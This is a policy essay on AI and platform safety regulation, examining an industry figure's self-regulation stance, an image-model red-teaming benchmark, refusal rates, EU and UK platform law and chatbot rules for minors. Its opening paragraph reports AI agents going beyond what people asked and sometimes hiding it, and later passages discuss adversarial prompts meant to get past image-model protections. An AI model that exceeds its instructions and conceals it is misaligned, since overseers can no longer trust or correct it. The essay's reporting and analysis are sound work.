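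Schwartz also told Bloomberg that he did not expect "models running around and hacking people anytime soon". His explanation covers how the agents got out better than it covers everything they did. METR, an independent research organisation, has recorded dozens of cases of agents going beyond what people had asked of them, and in some cases the agents tried to hide it. A badly configured test can give an agent internet access, but it does not explain why an agent would hide what it did.

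Schwartz still holds developers partly responsible. Alice tests models for them before release, and the first part of his 2023 framework covers training data, which mostly only developers can work on. The larger gap is in what deployers are told. Thorn asks developers to publish information about their models, including the steps they took to prevent child abuse, but Schwartz's framework contains no similar duty, and he keeps the names of the models Alice has tested confidential. A deployer that is supposed to define safety for its own product needs to know which weaknesses the developer found and which it left unfixed.

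### What ViSAFE Bench measured

Alice published comparative results from ViSAFE Bench, a safety test for image generators, on 25 November 2026. In a short summary, Alice reported that it had tested 14 models on 1,510 adversarial prompts, which are meant to get past a model's protections, and that half of all outputs were unsafe. That rate applies to adversarial prompts and does not show how often ordinary users receive unsafe images.

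Alice also said that high refusal rates hid unsafe images. Suppose one model refuses 80 out of 100 prompts and produces 20 images, 18 of them unsafe. Another refuses only 10 and produces 90 images, also with 18 unsafe. A buyer who compares refusals would think the first model is much more careful, but 90% of its images are unsafe, compared with 20% of the second's.

In the same example, the number of unsafe images depends on whether Alice counted refusals as outputs. If Alice sent every prompt to every model once, it made 21,140 attempts. Half of that would be 10,570 unsafe images if refusals were counted, and fewer if they weren't.

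Refusal rates also depend on what the testers ask for. *FVH-Bench* (2026), published in October, tests requests for images that can serve a harmful purpose without looking shocking, such as a forged bank letter. The eleven models it tested refused an average of only 2.45% of requests. Models can also refuse too much, so Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) scores them both on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones.

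Alice's summary also gives no method for deciding which images were unsafe, and the choice of method can change the result a great deal. Leng (2026) compared three automated checkers with human judgments of the same 400 images and found agreement rates of 59%, 73.5% and 89.2%. If half the images were unsafe, random guessing would agree with people about 50% of the time, only slightly less often than the weakest checker. The detectors in *FVH-Bench* differed even more. The weakest caught 1.6% of the harmful images, while the benchmark's own detector caught 80.4%.

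Alice has a commercial interest in the finding, and it has published a case study about helping an image-model developer prepare for a release. Its earlier test of six language models, which used more than 20,000 prompts in seven languages, has the same problem. ActiveFence advertised the test as the "first independent benchmarking report" on the models' safety, though the company sells its services to model developers.

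*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) gives some support to the general finding. It also found that image generators remained easy to mislead with adversarial or ambiguous prompts, although they did relatively well in regulated categories of images. This makes it believable that many of the 14 models failed under attack, but it doesn't confirm that they failed half the time.

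## Self-regulation and law: what Schwartz asks of each

Schwartz has accepted law as part of the answer to online harms on social platforms. For AI, at least in 2023, he preferred self-regulation, in which companies voluntarily agree on rules and enforce them themselves.

### What he said from 2022 to 2025

Schwartz's first essay on the subject, *The evolving standards for online accountability in 2022* (Schwartz, 2022), appeared in a trade magazine in February 2022. He predicted that new laws would make proactive detection an international baseline. Britain planned to make platforms find and remove new child abuse and terrorist material, Canada was following, and the EU was considering something similar. American companies would have to obey foreign laws at home if they wanted to do business abroad.

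Schwartz had doubts about the details of new proposals, which he said often seemed "more aspirational than practical". No automated tool could yet find harmful material that nobody had seen before, he wrote, so legislators were trying to push companies into inventing one. In July 2024, ActiveFence announced a tool for detecting previously unknown CSAM, according to its list of press releases, so the legislators' aim was not unreasonable.

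In the podcast with Garbo, which ActiveFence lists among items from 2022, Schwartz said regulation was without question driving companies to adopt safety technology, and he expected the British law to be the most interesting. He also thought companies had reasons of their own to act, which is the closest he has come to explaining why self-regulation might work. He said users would feel safer on platforms that looked for abuse early, so those platforms would "eventually win", and that some companies already paid staff partly for meeting safety targets.

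Schwartz's January 2023 World Economic Forum article began with Section 230, the 1996 US law that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. He argued that platforms had been left to deal with child abuse images, incitement and live-streamed attacks "with little guidance from legislative bodies", while critics attacked them for removing too much or too little. The EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Bill would provide guidance, but he thought they neglected what platforms had learned.

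Schwartz wanted lawmakers to draw on that experience before making voluntary practices compulsory. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a written description of child abuse counts as harmful content, or what to do with a post that is acceptable in one culture and harmful in another. He preferred the process behind the UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, which tells online services how to handle children's data. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the code, clarified it after talking to dozens of platforms. Groups such as FOSI could mediate between companies and governments. He concluded that action against some harms "cannot be up to technology platforms alone".

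In an ActiveFence blog post on 1 May 2023, Schwartz took a different line on AI, arguing that the most viable option was for the industry to agree on its own rules. He offered his four-part framework as a start. New developments were arriving daily, he wrote, and the chance to influence them was narrowing. He considered a slowdown improbable and wrote that "local regulatory measures are futile" because it was almost impossible to regulate technological progress. He asked public and private bodies to join forces but gave governments no particular job.

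Ten weeks later, on 10 July, Schwartz again praised a law, the DSA. In *Be Compliant with the DSA* (2023), ActiveFence's release for its transparency-report tools, he said the law was bringing "alignment and consistency" to the protection of platforms and users "on a global basis".

By 2025 the company was trying to influence AI regulation. In July, Alice (2025) announced a partnership with OpenPolicy, a firm that tracks legislation for businesses and gives them what it calls "a seat at the table". Alice said its red-teaming findings would help lawmakers base rules on real risks. The announcement gives the company's position and doesn't quote Schwartz.

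Schwartz himself commented that October, when Alice (2025) backed a US Senate bill, the Protecting America from Cyber Threats Act. The bill would restore legal protections, which had expired on 30 September, for companies that share details of malware, software flaws and attack methods with the government. He called these protections "the backbone of real-time collaboration". The bill would not require companies to share this information.

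### Do these statements fit together?

Schwartz's positions on regulation are mostly consistent if he separates law about user posts from law about AI. He dismissed regulation only when writing about AI. In his January article, he describes the new platform laws as making compulsory what some platforms had done for years, which may be a reason to treat the two differently. Nobody had comparable experience with chatbots in May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out. On this reading, industry works out the rules first and law follows, and the OpenPolicy partnership belongs to the second stage. However, Schwartz has never set out this sequence himself.

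It is less likely that Schwartz changed his mind, because he would have had to lose faith in regulation between January and May and recover it by July. It is harder to rule out that he adjusted his message to his audience. The January article addressed policymakers, the May post companies building AI, and the July release platforms that had to comply with the DSA. In January he complained that the DSA neglected platforms' expertise, but in July, when his company had a compliance product to sell, he only praised it. He didn't contradict himself, since a law can be consistent and still badly informed.

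The word "futile" is also a problem, even given the distinction between platforms and AI. In 2022 Schwartz explained how a foreign law can bind an American company that wants to do business abroad, and an AI developer that sells in Europe is in the same position. A single country may be unable to stop others from building more powerful AI, but it can still set conditions for selling a model to its residents. Schwartz's argument about technological progress therefore doesn't show that companies should write those conditions themselves.

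### What the DSA and the OSA require

His complaint about "little guidance" fit American law better than European law. Since 2017, Germany had required large social networks to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint. The EU had regulated platforms' liability since 2000. Christel Schaldemose, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the DSA, says in CSIS's *EU's Perspective on Digital Regulations* that the law grew out of those older rules, which predated Facebook.

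The DSA and Britain's Online Safety Act (OSA), as the bill became in October 2023, differ most on proactive detection.

| | DSA | OSA |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for illegal content | Article 8 forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor users | Services must take proportionate steps to prevent users from encountering the most serious illegal content |
| Acting on reports | Article 16 makes hosting services accept reports of illegal content and decide on them promptly | Services must let users report illegal content and remove it swiftly once they know about it |
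| Assessing risk | Services with at least 45 million monthly EU users assess "systemic risks" every year, including risks to minors and elections | Every regulated service assesses the risk of illegal content; services that children are likely to use also assess risks to children |
| Reporting to the public | All but small services report on moderation yearly, and the largest do so twice a year | Services in certain categories publish yearly reports on topics set by Ofcom |

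Article 16 of the DSA, known as notice and action, makes reactive moderation a legal requirement. A platform may also search for illegal posts on its own initiative, and under Article 7 it does not lose its protection from liability just for doing so in good faith. But the DSA leaves Schwartz's main recommendation voluntary. He predicted in 2022 that proactive moderation would become the baseline, which was right about Britain but largely wrong about the DSA.

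The DSA also does not seem to have ignored platforms' expertise. The European Commission consulted publicly before proposing it, and the risk assessments depend on what the largest platforms know about their own services. These platforms must identify the risks and choose measures against them, and an independent auditor then checks the work. It would be fairer to criticise the DSA for giving platforms too much influence over the assessment.

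The British law also has more in common with Schwartz's views than his January article suggests. Under section 1(3), the OSA's duties are meant to make services "safe by design". Parliament added this sentence in July 2023, after his article, and did not define the phrase. Ofcom gives the practical instructions in codes it writes after consulting companies and outside experts. A service that follows the codes counts as complying, though it may choose other measures. Schwartz praised a similar process in the Age Appropriate Design Code. That code, his favourite example of cooperation, was never purely voluntary, because it has a basis in statute and a regulator can fine companies for misusing children's data.

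Schwartz has made no known public comment on the Online Safety Act since it passed. ActiveFence says its guide to the earlier bill came from its general counsel.

Relying on platforms' knowledge also has a practical problem, because companies can lose it. David Evan Harris worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and Meta from 2018 to 2023. Harris (2024) told the US Senate that his former teams no longer existed, that trust and safety teams across the industry had shrunk dramatically, and that secrecy had increased. Harris had the kind of expertise Schwartz wanted lawmakers to hear, and he used it to argue for binding AI regulation.

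Regulators have started to enforce both laws. The European Commission issued its first DSA fine in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data. That October, Ofcom had fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring requests for information, and 4chan had already sued Ofcom in a US court. *Toward a Safer Internet* (Green and Wong, 2025) argues that the real test of these laws is whether they can produce results across borders. Schwartz's 2022 argument suggests they will when a company has business to protect in the regulator's territory. X has a large European business, while a small site with no staff or assets in Britain has much less reason to pay.

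### Chatbots and the EU KIDS Act

Both laws mainly concern what users post, so they fit chatbots poorly. According to New Digital Age, the OSA covers search engines, pornography sites and services where users see each other's content, including many games. Ofcom said in November 2024 that the act covers chatbots that let users share content or custom bots with each other, and chatbots that search several websites. The law as passed therefore left a gap for companion chatbots that only talk privately to one person.

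The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative practices, but its drafters did not have relationships with chatbots in mind, according to Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*. On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would regulate these relationships directly. It would cover companion bots and general chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess risks before launch and, unless they are small companies, keep monitoring those risks afterwards.

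Roeingh gives the example of a chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed the child and promises to always be there. None of these messages would trigger a filter, yet over several months they might make the child dependent on the bot. Schwartz's 2023 framework, which checks prompts and outputs, would probably miss this too. The KIDS Act is closer to the older meaning of safety by design because it covers defaults and features as well as answers.

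The proposal's rule on memory shows how difficult such a law is to write. By default, a chatbot could not reuse what a minor had told it in earlier conversations. The proposal makes an exception for safety, because a chatbot without access to a child's earlier mention of suicidal thoughts may miss a later warning sign. Providers would still have to work out which memories they need for that purpose. Roeingh also points out that the article does not expressly cover training, though training can make a model agreeable enough to encourage dependence. Schwartz wanted lawmakers to consult companies on details of this kind.

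### How the 2023 claims about AI have held up

One country's measures can have an immediate effect on AI. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, as Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

This was an executive order to one American company under existing powers, so it is weak evidence of whether a legislature can write good rules for AI. It also did nothing to stop developers in other countries, which may be what Schwartz meant by "local", but "futile" was too strong.

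California is a better test of legislation. The governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, and a revised version, SB 53, became law in 2025. According to Project Liberty, the sponsor's office invited companies to engage directly, and most accepted the result even though they didn't get everything they wanted. Schwartz had recommended much the same process for regulating platforms in January 2023.

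Self-regulation has a mixed record. In July 2023, less than three months after Schwartz's post, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release. These were close to the agreed rules he had asked for. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), companies have followed only half of the commitments. The group campaigns for binding rules and takes the figure from a press report, but even if companies had followed many more of the commitments, the public would still depend on their goodwill.

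Anthropic, one of Alice's named customers, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause AI development in February 2026. The Next Web covered the resulting criticism in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). Schwartz could reply that he had proposed common rules, and that a company that pauses alone mainly helps its competitors. That is a good reply, but someone also has to deal with companies that break common rules, and his framework gives no one that job.

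Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CBS in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies" (Fortune, 2025), and called for "responsible and thoughtful regulation". In 2023, Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, argued in the US Senate against relying on self-regulation. He warned, in IAPP's summary, that ethical principles and transparency are half measures without legal protections.

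Schwartz's recent account of the industry does not help the case for self-regulation either. According to Dina, he said in August 2026 that the industry had democratised capabilities faster than defences. He was explaining why companies need Alice's products, but his remark also describes what the industry did in the three years after he asked it to regulate itself.

### A duty of care, outside audits or narrower rules

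Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the US Congress to impose a duty of care on chatbot developers and deployers, who would have to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors, test for it and publish the results. This answers much of Schwartz's worry about speed, because a duty of this kind need not name any particular filter or training method and so would not go out of date whenever the technology changed.

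A duty of care would also apply to companies that refuse to join a voluntary agreement, so every competitor would at least have the same obligation. The group warns that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards if the large companies become stricter. In that case, companies that follow a voluntary rule could lose customers.

Much would depend on how courts interpret "reasonable" and "foreseeable". A lawsuit also usually comes after someone has been hurt, and by then the company may not have enough money to pay. Families blame Character.AI's chatbots for several teenage suicides. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and Disney has opened the bidding for a licence to its technology at $20 million. The testing requirement therefore matters more than the right to sue, because testing can prevent harm even if the developer later goes bankrupt.

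Luca Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, argues against leaving that testing to the companies. Belli co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team and saw how easily platforms could withdraw data access they had given researchers voluntarily. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers studying its political advertising in 2021. Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle a year later. The DSA now gives researchers a legal right to some platform data.

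Outside checks matter even more for chatbots, whose conversations are private. Belli says the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 still depend mainly on self-assessment, with the company choosing the method and defining the harm. He compares this with food, where the law defines what is safe and public authorities take samples. It is easier to agree on a safe level of bacteria than on when a chatbot has become too affectionate, but an auditor could still check whether a company ran the tests it described and reported the failures. Alice could do such work, but it would not be independent when auditing a developer that already pays it for red teaming.

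Alex Ambrose's position in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is closer to Schwartz's. She recommends parental controls, industry best practices and narrow legal safeguards against documented harms. She opposes age checks for every user and a ban on chatbots for minors. States had introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills by August 2026, and she warns that a patchwork of laws would be expensive to follow without protecting children well.

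This is a better objection to local regulation than Schwartz's. Fifty different laws may well change what companies do, but a developer could spend its safety budget on satisfying conflicting definitions. A federal law could solve that problem, and Ambrose proposes part of one. Parents could mark a device as a child's, and services with age-restricted content would have to check for the mark and block that content. Nobody else would have to prove their age, but the system would not help a child whose parents never turned it on. Ambrose also wants policymakers to address children's conversations about suicide, which is a more specific goal for the law than Schwartz set in 2023.
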